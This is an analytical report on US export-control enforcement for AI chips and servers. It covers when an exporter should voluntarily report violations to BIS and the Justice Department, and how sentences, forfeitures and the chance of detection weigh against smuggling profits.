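Suppose that in the spring of 2026 an American server maker exported ten AI servers, worth $3 million, to a customer in Malaysia. In December its support desk receives a repair request for one of them from a data centre in Shenzhen. The company's lawyers then find an email in the sales file in which the customer told a salesman where the servers were really going. As far as the company knows, nobody in the government has noticed. It can report itself, which lawyers call voluntary self-disclosure, to BIS, to the Justice Department, to both or to neither.

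Now that the company knows about the violation, it would commit another by repairing or servicing the servers without first getting permission from BIS. It has to at least refuse the repair, and the customer may well guess why.

### Reporting to BIS

Under BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure*, a report is not voluntary and earns no credit if the bureau or another federal agency has already learned much the same facts elsewhere and opened an inquiry. The company's senior management must also know about and authorise the report, which is awkward if a senior manager is implicated, as prosecutors allege is the case at Super Micro.

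The company should send BIS a short notice as soon as possible after finding the violation. It can telephone if there is still a chance to stop the goods from reaching the wrong buyer. It then has 180 days to deliver a full account, with the names and addresses of everyone involved, the value and classification of the goods, and copies of shipping papers and emails. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports, so a company that set out to report ten servers may find many more to report. A company official must certify that the account is true, and a false statement in it is a separate violation.

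BIS treats a company's report of its own violation as a reason for a lower penalty, but it decides how much weight to give the report and can still refer the case to prosecutors. A company that misses the 180-day deadline may lose some or all of the credit for reporting, and it gets none for violations it leaves out. BIS can extend the deadline, but may ask the company to agree to pause the time limit for bringing a case.

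Companies with trivial violations get a better deal. According to BIS's exporter guidance, *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, they can file a short account and expect a warning letter or no action within 60 days. A violation that put AI servers in Shenzhen is very unlikely to count as trivial. BIS introduced this fast track in June 2022 but had seen no material change in the number of reports by its next policy update, WTTL reported.

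Under that update, from April 2023, if a company finds a significant violation and deliberately decides not to report it, BIS will count the decision against the company when setting a penalty. BIS wrote this policy into the EAR in September 2024, along with the contents of two other memoranda, according to Crowell & Moring (2024). The policy applies only to a company that has "uncovered" a violation, so it could encourage some companies not to look for violations. The server maker's lawyers have already read the email, so the company can no longer choose not to look.

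### Reporting to the Justice Department

The email also makes this a possible criminal case, because the salesman may have known the sale was unlawful. A report to BIS alone would not protect the company from prosecution. BIS might also pass the case to prosecutors, and the company could then be too late to make a voluntary report to them.

Under the 2024 policy of the Justice Department's National Security Division, a company that reported itself, cooperated and fixed its problems could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off charges as long as the company keeps to certain terms. In March 2026 the department replaced that policy with a single one for nearly all corporate crime, under which the normal result is a declination, a decision not to prosecute at all. The change is smaller than it sounds because, as the law firm Steptoe noted, companies that qualified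 under the old policy did not normally pay a criminal fine either.

According to the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, updated in July 2026, prosecutors will decline to prosecute a company if it reported the violation voluntarily, cooperated fully and promptly remedied the violation, and if there were no "aggravating circumstances". The company must still give up its profits from the violation and compensate any victims.

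To count as voluntary, the report must reach prosecutors before they know about the misconduct and before exposure is imminent, and the company must make it reasonably soon after finding out. It gets no credit for a report it already had a duty to make. If an employee goes to the department first, the company can still qualify by reporting within 120 days of receiving the employee's internal complaint, according to the National Law Review. The server maker should therefore note the date its support engineer raised the repair request.

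Full cooperation is a lot of work. According to another article in the National Law Review, it includes giving prosecutors regular updates and evidence from abroad, disciplining those responsible, and controlling employees' use of personal and disappearing messages. A company with staff in China may be unable to do some of this, because Chinese law restricts giving evidence to foreign prosecutors.

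If the report comes too late to be voluntary, or there are aggravating circumstances, the company can still get a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years. The company would have no outside monitor and would pay 50 to 75 per cent less than the low end of the guideline fine. Prosecutors can withhold this agreement if the circumstances are particularly bad, and they promise no particular outcome to a company that never reports.

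Companies will find it hardest to predict what prosecutors will regard as aggravating. Prosecutors consider the seriousness of the offence, how far it had spread through the company, the harm it did and whether the company had offended before. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, pointed out that the National Security Division had always offered less leniency than other divisions because it saw export crimes as unusually serious. If the division treats every export of AI servers to China as serious enough to count as aggravating, the offer of a declination will be of little use to the companies that sell them.

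The two offices also want separate reports. In March 2026, the National Security Division asked companies to report export crimes directly to it. A report to BIS alone generally earns no credit with prosecutors, though they can make an exception if the company acted in good faith (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*). If the server maker decides to report, it should probably notify both offices on the same day. A company that has found only a clerical mistake has less reason to notify prosecutors.

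### Companies that reported themselves

The National Security Division declined to prosecute two organisations that reported themselves under its own self-disclosure policy, the biochemical company MilliporeSigma in 2024 and the non-profit Universities Space Research Association in 2025. Neither case is a good guide for a server maker. Fagell and his co-authors describe both organisations as victims of employees who caused the export violations while defrauding them. Neither organisation profited, and the security stakes were fairly low. The software company SAP also reported itself, but it had made several million dollars from sales to Iran and received a non-prosecution agreement in 2021.

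Bosch is a closer match because it is an ordinary business that profited from sales to a Chinese customer. In June 2026, it received the division's first declination under the new policy. According to the Department of Justice letter setting out the terms, *Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), Bosch reported to both BIS and prosecutors before finishing its own investigation. It also added 66 people to its trade compliance staff.

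The declination did not increase the total Bosch paid, because the Justice Department and BIS each credited part of what Bosch paid the other.

Bosch had missed several warnings. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), a contractor told Bosch's sensor subsidiary in September 2020 to assume that it might not be allowed to send Huawei products the contractor had worked on. In May 2023 an employee sent managers guidance suggesting that the Huawei rule might apply to them. One executive asked to discuss it in person, and BIS found no evidence that anyone followed up. A month later another supplier cited Seagate's $300 million penalty. The sales to Huawei continued until September 2024.

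Prosecutors used suppliers' warnings to help convict Wu, and they might have read Bosch's emails the same way if they had found them on their own. Instead they blamed compliance staff who were "ill-equipped" to interpret the rule. But Rosenbaum and colleagues describe the violations as not wilful, and if that is right, Bosch may not have committed a crime that prosecutors could decline to charge. The server maker's email about Shenzhen is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. No seller of AI chips or servers is known to have received a declination over a diverted shipment, so the policy is untested in cases like this company's.

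Cadence, which did not report itself, pleaded guilty and paid 3.1 times the value of its exports, while Bosch paid half the value of its own. Some of that difference must be due to the companies' conduct, since Cadence's employees had knowingly supplied a restricted customer.

The civil cases do not clearly show how much self-reporting reduces a penalty. *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026) contrasts the penalties of $500,000 for GlobalFoundries and $1 million for Teledyne FLIR, which reported themselves, with $252.5 million for Applied Materials, which did not. Applied Materials' exports were worth only about seven times as much as GlobalFoundries', so export value explains little of the gap between their penalties. But Applied Materials had also built a special route for one restricted customer, while GlobalFoundries had made a data-entry error.

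Bosch and Seagate are a fairer comparison, because both broke the same rule by selling to Huawei. Bosch reported itself and paid 50 per cent of the value of its sales, while Seagate, which is not known to have reported itself, paid 27 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because BIS changed its penalty guidelines between the two cases, but it gives companies little reason to report themselves.

### What the $3 million shipment could cost

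The legal maximum penalty for one violation worth $3 million is $6 million. BIS's guidelines give the starting figures below, where "egregious" means especially serious.

| Type of case | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to $1.5 million (half the value) | Up to $3 million (the full value) |
| Egregious | Up to $3 million (half the maximum) | Up to $6 million (the maximum) |

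The salesman's email could put the case in the second row. The first row would be more likely if BIS decided that he had acted alone and misunderstood the rules.

Until September 2024, BIS capped the starting figure for the penalty in ordinary cases at $125,000 per violation if the company had reported it and $250,000 if it had not. BIS then abolished the caps, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Enhances Its Enforcement Discretion* describes. In an ordinary case involving the $3 million shipment, the highest starting figure after a report therefore rose from $125,000 to $1.5 million. The most a company can save by reporting also rose from $125,000 to $1.5 million. The change gives a company that expects to be caught a stronger reason to report, but it makes reporting far more expensive for one that expects to avoid detection.

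By a rough calculation, reporting an ordinary violation saves the company money on average only if the chance of discovery is above 50 per cent. This assumes it would pay $1.5 million, the top starting figure, if it reported, and $3 million if it stayed silent and was caught. If BIS treated the silence as a reason to call the case egregious, the penalty could reach $6 million and the break-even chance would fall to 25 per cent. With a criminal case as well, at the rate Cadence paid, discovery would cost $9.3 million and the break-even chance would be about 16 per cent.

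Nobody knows the chance of discovery, but a company could easily believe it was below 16 per cent. BIS's penalties alone may therefore not persuade a company that thinks only about money to report itself. The calculation leaves out important consequences of both reporting and staying silent, including legal fees, a possible ban on exporting and the risk of prison for employees.

### Reasons to stay silent, and the replies

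Some companies may stay silent because BIS still fines those that report. It fined Exyte $1.5 million for violations the company had disclosed itself, when the legal maximum was more than $5 million, according to Mondaq (2026). Disclosure probably saved Exyte less than the full difference of at least $3.5 million, because BIS usually settles for less than the maximum anyway. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, warned that companies may prefer to deal with violations internally if BIS starts treating those that come forward more harshly.

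Reporting a violation can also lead to lawsuits, because BIS publishes its settlements and shareholders can read in them what the company did and when. But a company that doesn't report can still be sued. Shareholders have sued both Seagate and Super Micro, and neither suit is known to have begun with a company reporting itself. If the violation comes out later, shareholders can also complain that managers hid it.

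The risk to employees is harder to answer. BIS wants the names of everyone involved, and a declination protects only the company. Bosch's letter expressly leaves prosecutors free to charge individuals. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said when announcing the new policy that one aim of rewarding companies was to hold "the individual wrongdoers" accountable, according to the Department of Justice. By reporting, the server maker would in effect hand over its salesman, who might tell prosecutors that his managers knew. A manager who fears that has a personal reason to oppose reporting, even if it would be better for the company. The board should therefore exclude anyone who worked on the sale from the decision.

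A company that reports its own violation also has no legal right to leniency. BIS's rule creates no enforceable benefits, and prosecutors can reopen Bosch's case if they learn something that changes their assessment.

The authorities' best reply is that the company does not control whether the violation stays secret. In the example, the customer, the salesman, the support engineer and the lawyers all know something about the shipment. The lawyers must normally keep it confidential, but any of the others could talk. The government generally has five years to bring a civil or criminal case under ECRA, so the company would need all of them to stay quiet until 2031. If agents arrested the customer for something else, he could offer evidence against the company in return for a lighter sentence.

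Waiting to report may also become more expensive. Export penalties are rising, and bills before Congress could raise them further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

The email is probably reason enough for this company to report. It is evidence of a possible crime, the lawyers cannot lawfully destroy it, and it would look much worse after two years of silence. A company with only a vague suspicion has a harder choice.

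### Reporting another company's violation

Without the email, the server maker might conclude that its customer had deceived it and that it had broken no rule itself. It would generally have no duty to tell BIS about the customer, but it could not knowingly service the diverted servers without permission.

Anyone can notify BIS of someone else's violation, including through a confidential form, and ask for permission to deal with the goods. A company making this request has to provide much the same details as in a report about itself. BIS will not treat the notice as a self-disclosure if the company believes it did nothing wrong and prefers not to have the notice treated as one. BIS will normally agree if the company only wants to bring the servers back to the United States, but a data centre in Shenzhen is unlikely to return them.

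In February 2024 Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that a freight forwarder had received a lighter penalty for its own export violations after informing on another company. A seller with no violation of its own has no penalty to reduce, so it gains less from informing. The Justice Department's policy doesn't help such a seller either, because a declination is for companies that report their own misconduct.

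A seller that reports its customer also invites BIS to examine the sale, including any warning signs the seller missed. If the seller is unsure whether its own staff were at fault, it would be safer to file the notice as a self-disclosure too. Otherwise BIS might find evidence of their fault first, such as a salesman's email, and the seller could lose the credit for reporting it.

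## Sentences and forfeitures weighed against smuggling profits

A smuggler deciding whether to ship AI chips has little basis so far for estimating the likely punishment, which could include prison. By early December 2026, American courts had handed down only one publicly known prison sentence in an AI chip case, and it was for a year and a day.

### How a judge reaches a sentence

After a conviction, a probation officer writes a report for the judge that includes a recommended range of months in prison, based on the federal sentencing guidelines. The guidelines give each offence a level from 1 to 43, and a table converts the level and the defendant's criminal record into a range. Prosecutors and defence lawyers can dispute the calculation. Since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005, judges must consider the range but need not stay inside it. They must also consider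 how serious the crime was, whether the sentence will deter others and what similar defendants received.

Section 2M5.1, the export guideline disputed in Shih's case, sets a starting offense level of 26 for evading national security controls or controls on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and 14 in most other cases. A guilty plea normally lowers the level by three, or by two if the level is below 16. Since November 2023, most defendants with no criminal record can get another two levels off, though not if they led or managed the scheme.

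| First offender | Months if the level starts at 26 | Months if the level starts at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| No reductions | 63–78 | 15–21 |
| After a guilty plea | 46–57 | 10–16 |
| After a guilty plea, with the reduction for having no record | 37–46 | 6–12 |

The Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, can amend them every November, so lawyers have to check the edition in force on the day of sentencing.

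The starting offense level is the same for smuggling one H100 as for smuggling ten thousand. This is unusual for a crime committed for money. Under the fraud guideline, for example, the level rises with the size of the loss. The commentary to section 2M5.1 lets judges consider the volume of trade, the amount of planning and the threat to security, so a large shipment can still bring a longer sentence, but the judge decides how much longer.

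Other guidelines can raise or lower the level. Leading a scheme with at least five participants adds four levels, while playing a minimal part in one subtracts four. A smuggler who also launders the money usually gets two more levels. If a jury convicted one of the Tampa defendants of both crimes, the level could therefore be 28, which carries 78–97 months. Prosecutors can also ask for a lower sentence for someone who has given them substantial help, as Hsu and Sun presumably hope they will.

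### The known sentence and the pending ones

Clough (2026) reported in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that on 12 June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The extra day makes the defendant eligible for good-conduct credit, which federal prisoners can earn only on sentences longer than a year. The credit is up to 54 days per year, so the defendant could be released after little more than ten months.

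The case adds a conviction to those of Hsu, Hao Global and Sun. It is unclear whether the defendant is Chuan Geng or Shiwei Yang. The US Department of Justice says prosecutors charged these two Chinese nationals in the same district in 2025. Prosecutors originally charged them with violating ECRA, not with conspiracy, but charges often change in a plea bargain.

The sentence is far below the ranges for evading national security controls, even after both reductions. It would fit the 10–16 month range for a defendant who started at offense level 14 and pleaded guilty. The judge may have accepted the argument that BIS controls these chips for regional stability rather than national security, in which case other defendants can hope for similar treatment. But the defendant may instead have cooperated or played a small part, in which case the sentence would be a poor guide to later ones.

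Some people who evaded controls on exports to Russia have received longer terms. MLex's *Kansas businessman, Latvian broker sentenced to US prison over avionics scheme* (2026), published on the day of the chip sentence, reported 32 months for a former avionics executive and 28 months for a broker. A Washington State resident got 18 months after pleading guilty in a separate conspiracy, according to Law360's *Wash. Resident Gets 18 Months For Russia Export Conspiracy*. Three people are too few to show that judges are more lenient about chips. All three terms are also below 37 months, the bottom of the lowest level-26 range in the table.

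Hsu's sentence should be a better guide, because he has admitted so much of what he did. Covering Katy News reported that the court let him stay free on bond and set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but no outcome is publicly known. A detailed Wire China article published eleven days after that date mentioned his plea but no sentence. Courts often wait to sentence a cooperating defendant until he has testified, and the trial of Gong and Yuan had not begun by mid-June.

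| Defendant | Prison sentence | Fine or forfeiture | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese national, California | 1 year and 1 day | None known | Sentenced 12 June 2026 |
| Alan Hsu | Not known | None known | Pleaded guilty; sentencing first set for 18 February 2026, outcome unknown |
| Hao Global | Not applicable | None known | Pleaded guilty; outcome of sentencing unknown |
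| Ting-Wei Sun | Pending | Two bank accounts frozen | Pleaded guilty; sentencing set for 8 September 2027 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | None | None | Pleaded not guilty; due in court on 3 May 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | None | None | Fugitive |
| Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan | None known | Goods seized; no order known | Pleaded not guilty; trial postponed, new date unknown |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen (Tampa) | None known | Prosecutors seek 50 H200s | Charged; outcome unknown |
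| Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang | None known, unless one of them is the defendant in the first row | None known | Charged; outcome unknown |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | None known | None known | Charged; outcome unknown |
| Greg Lui | None known | None known | Charged in September 2026; outcome unknown |

The table may be incomplete, because EconoTimes's December summary of five American cases mentioned "judgments" in the plural without listing them. No court in Singapore or Taiwan is known to have sentenced anyone over AI chips.

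Defendants can also be jailed long before any sentence. Gong and Yuan were in custody in December 2025. If they are still there, each has already spent longer in jail than the California defendant may have to. Non-citizens face deportation as well, since immigration law makes violating an export ban a ground for removal. That would be a heavy loss for someone with a family and a business in the United States, but not for someone who planned to return to China anyway.

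### Fines, seizures and forfeitures

The large sums in news reports mostly come from other kinds of cases. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that BIS had announced over 12 months for what it called the illegal smuggling of semiconductor technology to China. Applied Materials' $252.5 million penalty and Cadence's $95 million civil penalty and $72.5 million criminal fine add up to $420 million before credits. These two companies, neither of which was selling AI chips, therefore probably account for nearly all of Fortune's total.

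MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) reports that the government seized $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash in the Texas case. The government is not known to have obtained a forfeiture order for that property, and a court must hear any other claims to it before the government can keep it permanently. The people behind the Colorado company that demanded the New Jersey goods back could make a claim, but they would have to explain to a federal judge how they acquired GPUs that were labelled as adapters.

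The financial loss from a seizure falls on whoever paid for the goods, who may not be the person arrested. A middleman who buys with a customer's money, as Hsu did, can have a $6 million shipment seized and lose little of his own money, unless the customer makes him repay it.

Forfeiture of proceeds can cost the middleman much more, depending on how the court defines them. Someone convicted under ECRA forfeits the gross proceeds and cannot deduct what the chips cost. Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling, which falls under a general forfeiture law. That law allows a deduction for direct costs when the crime consists of selling lawful goods illegally, but not when it involves "unlawful activities". Unless his plea agreement settles the amount, Hsu's lawyers could argue that a GPU is a lawful product and that he should forfeit only his margin. Prosecutors would answer that smuggling is plainly an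 unlawful activity. For the first order alone, the two readings differ by about $10.8 million, the amount he paid for the boards.

The government can collect only what a defendant has. Hao Global faces probation and a fine, The Dallas Express reported. The maximum fine is twice its gross gain, which would exceed $100 million if the court counted everything the company received from China. But the company had virtually no assets, according to the US attorney quoted by KEDT (2025). Fines on individuals tend to be small compared with the sums in these cases. Shih had to pay $300,000, according to the US Department of Justice.

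### What smugglers earn

No commission rate or profit margin for an American defendant appears to be public. Hsu's share can't be calculated from the totals in the Texas case, because "more than $50 million" came from China and about $53 million went to Lenovo, which leaves no visible profit. When Fortune Global sent him $1.5 million, he passed exactly that amount on to Lenovo. His commission must have come from later payments or through some other route.

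Matthew Kelly's draft note in the Georgia case mentioned profits of millions of dollars per order. A profit of $2 million on the $61.8 million purchase order would be a margin of about 3 per cent, and $9 million would be about 15 per cent. Kelly was trying to attract partners, so he had a reason to exaggerate, and he may have been referring to a different order.

Smugglers of newer chips may earn far more, if the roughly $287,000 per server in the Keelung case is profit rather than revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, considers China willing to "pay a lot" to catch up in AI (*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*, 2026).

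The profit is also unlikely to be shared evenly. In the Singapore case, the police allege that Alan Wei received about 40 times as much as his head of sales or his chief financial officer.

### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler gains G if nobody finds out and loses L if the authorities catch and punish him, which happens with probability p. On average he gains (1 − p)G − pL, so smuggling pays as long as p is below G/(G + L).

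Hsu's first order, for example, was for $10.8 million. His margin is unknown, so the table uses three assumed margins. G is $540,000 at 5 per cent of the purchase price, $1.08 million at 10 per cent, and $3.24 million at 30 per cent.

The losses are also assumptions. The middleman in the table uses a customer's money and has $500,000 of his own to lose. The trader buys the boards with his own money and loses all $10.8 million when agents seize them. He would lose the same amount if he delivered the boards and a court then took the whole sale price. Each year in prison counts as a $1 million loss, which is a guess, since some people would accept less and many would refuse any sum. The longer prison term is 4.3 years, the middle of the 46–57 month range.

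| Loss if caught | Break-even chance at a 5% margin | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middleman: savings only | 52% | 68% | 87% |
| Middleman: savings and 1 year in prison | 26% | 42% | 68% |
| Middleman: savings and 4.3 years | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| Trader: goods only | 5% | 9% | 23% |
| Trader: goods and 4.3 years | 3% | 7% | 18% |

A middleman with a 10 per cent margin and no fear of prison would profit on average unless the chance of capture were above 68 per cent. A sentence like the one in California would lower that threshold to 42 per cent, and a sentence in the guideline range would lower it to 18 per cent. Prison makes much less difference for the trader because losing the goods already costs so much. If a court took only the middleman's margin and imposed no prison sentence, L would be zero and smuggling would be profitable on average unless capture were certain.

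By the same calculation, a guideline that ignores the value of the goods deters larger schemes less. On Hsu's full $160 million agreement, a 10 per cent margin would be $16 million. If the middleman still stood to lose his savings and spend 4.3 years in prison, the break-even chance would rise from 18 to 77 per cent. A judge can impose a longer sentence for a larger scheme, but the smuggler cannot know in advance how much longer it will be.

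Helpers are probably easier to deter than organisers. If three people split the $1.08 million equally and each faced 4.3 years in prison, smuggling would be worthwhile for each of them only if the chance of capture were below 7 per cent. Someone paid a few hundred dollars to stick on labels has even less to gain, but may not know the risk.

The chance of being caught at least once also rises with each order. If the chance is 10 per cent per order, it reaches 65 per cent over ten orders. But being caught may mean losing a shipment rather than going to prison. BIS stopped Hsu's goods in Atlanta in February 2025, and he remained free to arrange more pickups until May.

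Buyers in China have the least to fear, because American agents cannot arrest them there. They can treat seizures as a cost of doing business. If agents stop one prepaid shipment in ten and the buyer recovers nothing, each GPU that arrives costs about 11 per cent more (1 ÷ 0.9), an increase that a buyer who badly wants the chips could easily accept.

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, raising the chance of capture and raising the penalty both make smuggling less attractive. But in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment, and that making already long sentences longer does little.

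One likely reason is that people give less weight to a punishment that is distant and uncertain. Sun will not be sentenced until September 2027, almost four years after the Super Micro scheme allegedly began. Greg Lui was arrested in October 2026 over exports in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026). If the charges are true, he faced no visible consequences for at least 20 months after his last export.

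Most of the research Nagin reviewed concerns police and ordinary crime. Traders who buy servers for millions of dollars may calculate more carefully than burglars, so the length of a sentence could matter more to them. In a 2016 review of studies on corporate crime, Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found the clearest effects where authorities combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties, rather than relying on one.

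The messages in the chip cases fit Nagin's view fairly well. Stanley Zheng wanted Kelly to delete the references to China to avoid attracting attention, and Yuan's superior called the A100 shipment "too risky" only after BIS had stopped it. No one in the published messages discusses the length of prison terms. But prosecutors choose messages that help prove guilt, so the complaints may have left out any such discussion.

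### How many smugglers BIS can catch

The certainty of punishment depends largely on how many people are looking for violations. Congress gave BIS about $191 million a year for fiscal 2024 and 2025, to cover licensing as well as enforcement. The penalty on Applied Materials alone was larger than that, but penalties go to the Treasury, so BIS cannot spend them. CyberScoop reported that Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called smuggling widespread and BIS chronically under-resourced.

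BIS has also lost experienced people. The Wire China described a steady exodus since the start of 2025 and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration had forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technological progress. Miller & Chevalier found significant staff turnover and disruption from a long government shutdown. Neither account includes the number of criminal investigators who left, so the effect on smuggling cases is hard to measure. The FBI can make up for some of the losses. When prosecutors announced the Super Micro case, one of its assistant directors called export violations "among the FBI's highest priorities," according to the US Department of Justice.

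Looser licensing may add to enforcement work. If BIS approves H200 sales to China, someone has to check that the buyers keep to the license conditions. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* predicted that more licensed trade would require more resources to monitor and would also increase the pressure to stop unlicensed sales. But Chinese companies that can buy H200s legally have less reason to smuggle them, which would leave agents more time to investigate smuggling of the B200 and newer chips.

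Estimates of how much smuggling goes undetected are very rough. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At eight GPUs per server, the Earthmade case involves about 8,500 chips over two years, or about 6 per cent of the median estimate for 2024 alone. The Super Micro case could greatly raise the share of smuggled chips covered by prosecutions if most of Company-1's servers went to China, but nobody has established that.

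Even an accurate share would not give the p in the formula, because a single large case can cover thousands of GPUs but only a handful of people, while dozens of small traders go unnoticed. Grunewald told The Wire China that he understood "quite a lot of people" to be smuggling opportunistically, often owners of legitimate trading companies who had noticed how profitable GPUs were. They may be easier to deter than a professional network because they have a lawful business to lose, but each is harder to find.

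Grunewald's preferred remedy is to reward informants, ideally with a percentage of the penalty. This looks like an inexpensive way to catch more smugglers, since they need suppliers, warehouse workers and freight agents, any of whom could report them for the reward. In a case like the Texas one, however, an informant would get nothing from a percentage of a fine that Hao Global cannot pay. Congress would need to let informants share in seized goods as well, or fund the rewards from penalties on large companies.

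### Whether the arrests have changed anything

Smuggling continued after agents began to intervene. The seizure of the Atlanta shipment did not deter Hsu, but it led him to switch to the relabelling network, which was slower and more expensive and gave agents more people to question.

In the Super Micro case, cameras recorded people in the warehouse using the hair dryer on 18 December 2025, ten days after prosecutors announced the Texas arrests. The timing is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because the real servers had allegedly been in China for months. The people in the warehouse could not undo that, and the arrests may only have given them a stronger reason to hide it.

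Recent purchases are better evidence. The Keelung defendants allegedly dealt in B300 servers, which Nvidia began to ship only in the second half of 2025, so they were probably active after the Los Angeles arrests that August. Beihang University bought its A100 workstation in March 2026. In February 2026 an unnamed senior official told Reuters that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, according to The Wire China. One anonymous official is weak evidence about DeepSeek, but the three examples together make it hard to argue that the first prosecutions closed the market.

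The prosecutions may still have reduced the smuggling trade, since a trader who read about the arrests and turned down an order would go unnoticed. The cases could also have affected suppliers more than smugglers. EconoTimes reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and its board. However, Congress was questioning the company about China that same week, and that questioning may have mattered more than any indictment.

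The Justice Department presents the prosecutions as part of a long campaign. John Eisenberg, who heads its National Security Division, promised to "vigorously enforce" the export laws when he announced the Texas case, according to the department. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, told FOX 13 that the effort to get American technology to China had been going on "for decades". The scale of sales alleged in the Super Micro indictment suggests that some customers find smuggled chips useful for building data centres. Nvidia says they are of little use for that, in which case heavy penalties would hardly be needed.

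Lennart Heim told The Wire China that the ideal amount of smuggling is zero, but that reaching zero would not be cost-effective. He favours asking sellers for more due diligence and accepting that some chips will still get through. That seems a sensible standard. Under it, enforcement would have failed if enough GPUs got through to train a leading AI model, but not if a few hundred reached a university.

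### Why the number of prosecutions is a poor measure

American prosecutors have brought more AI chip cases since 2025, but that alone doesn't show whether smuggling has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Suppose smugglers run 100 schemes a year and agents catch 10 per cent of them, leading to ten cases. If better enforcement raised the chance of capture to 25 per cent and deterred all but 40 of the schemes, there would again be ten cases, even though smuggling had fallen by more than half.

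The count can also rise because the Justice Department moves prosecutors from other work, or fall because Commerce officials obstruct investigations, as insiders alleged to CBS News. It lags well behind events, so the 2026 total includes the Earthmade exports of 2023 and 2024.

The price of smuggled GPUs inside China would be a better measure. If enforcement makes smuggling riskier, smugglers should charge more for each chip, widening the gap between the Chinese black-market price and the ordinary price abroad. Analysts would need to track the same chip model over time and allow for changes in demand, new Chinese chips and American policy. Permission to sell H200s, for instance, could narrow the gap for that chip even if agents were catching more smugglers. B200 and B300 prices would be easier to interpret because the January 2026 rule did not allow legal sales of those chips on the same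 terms.
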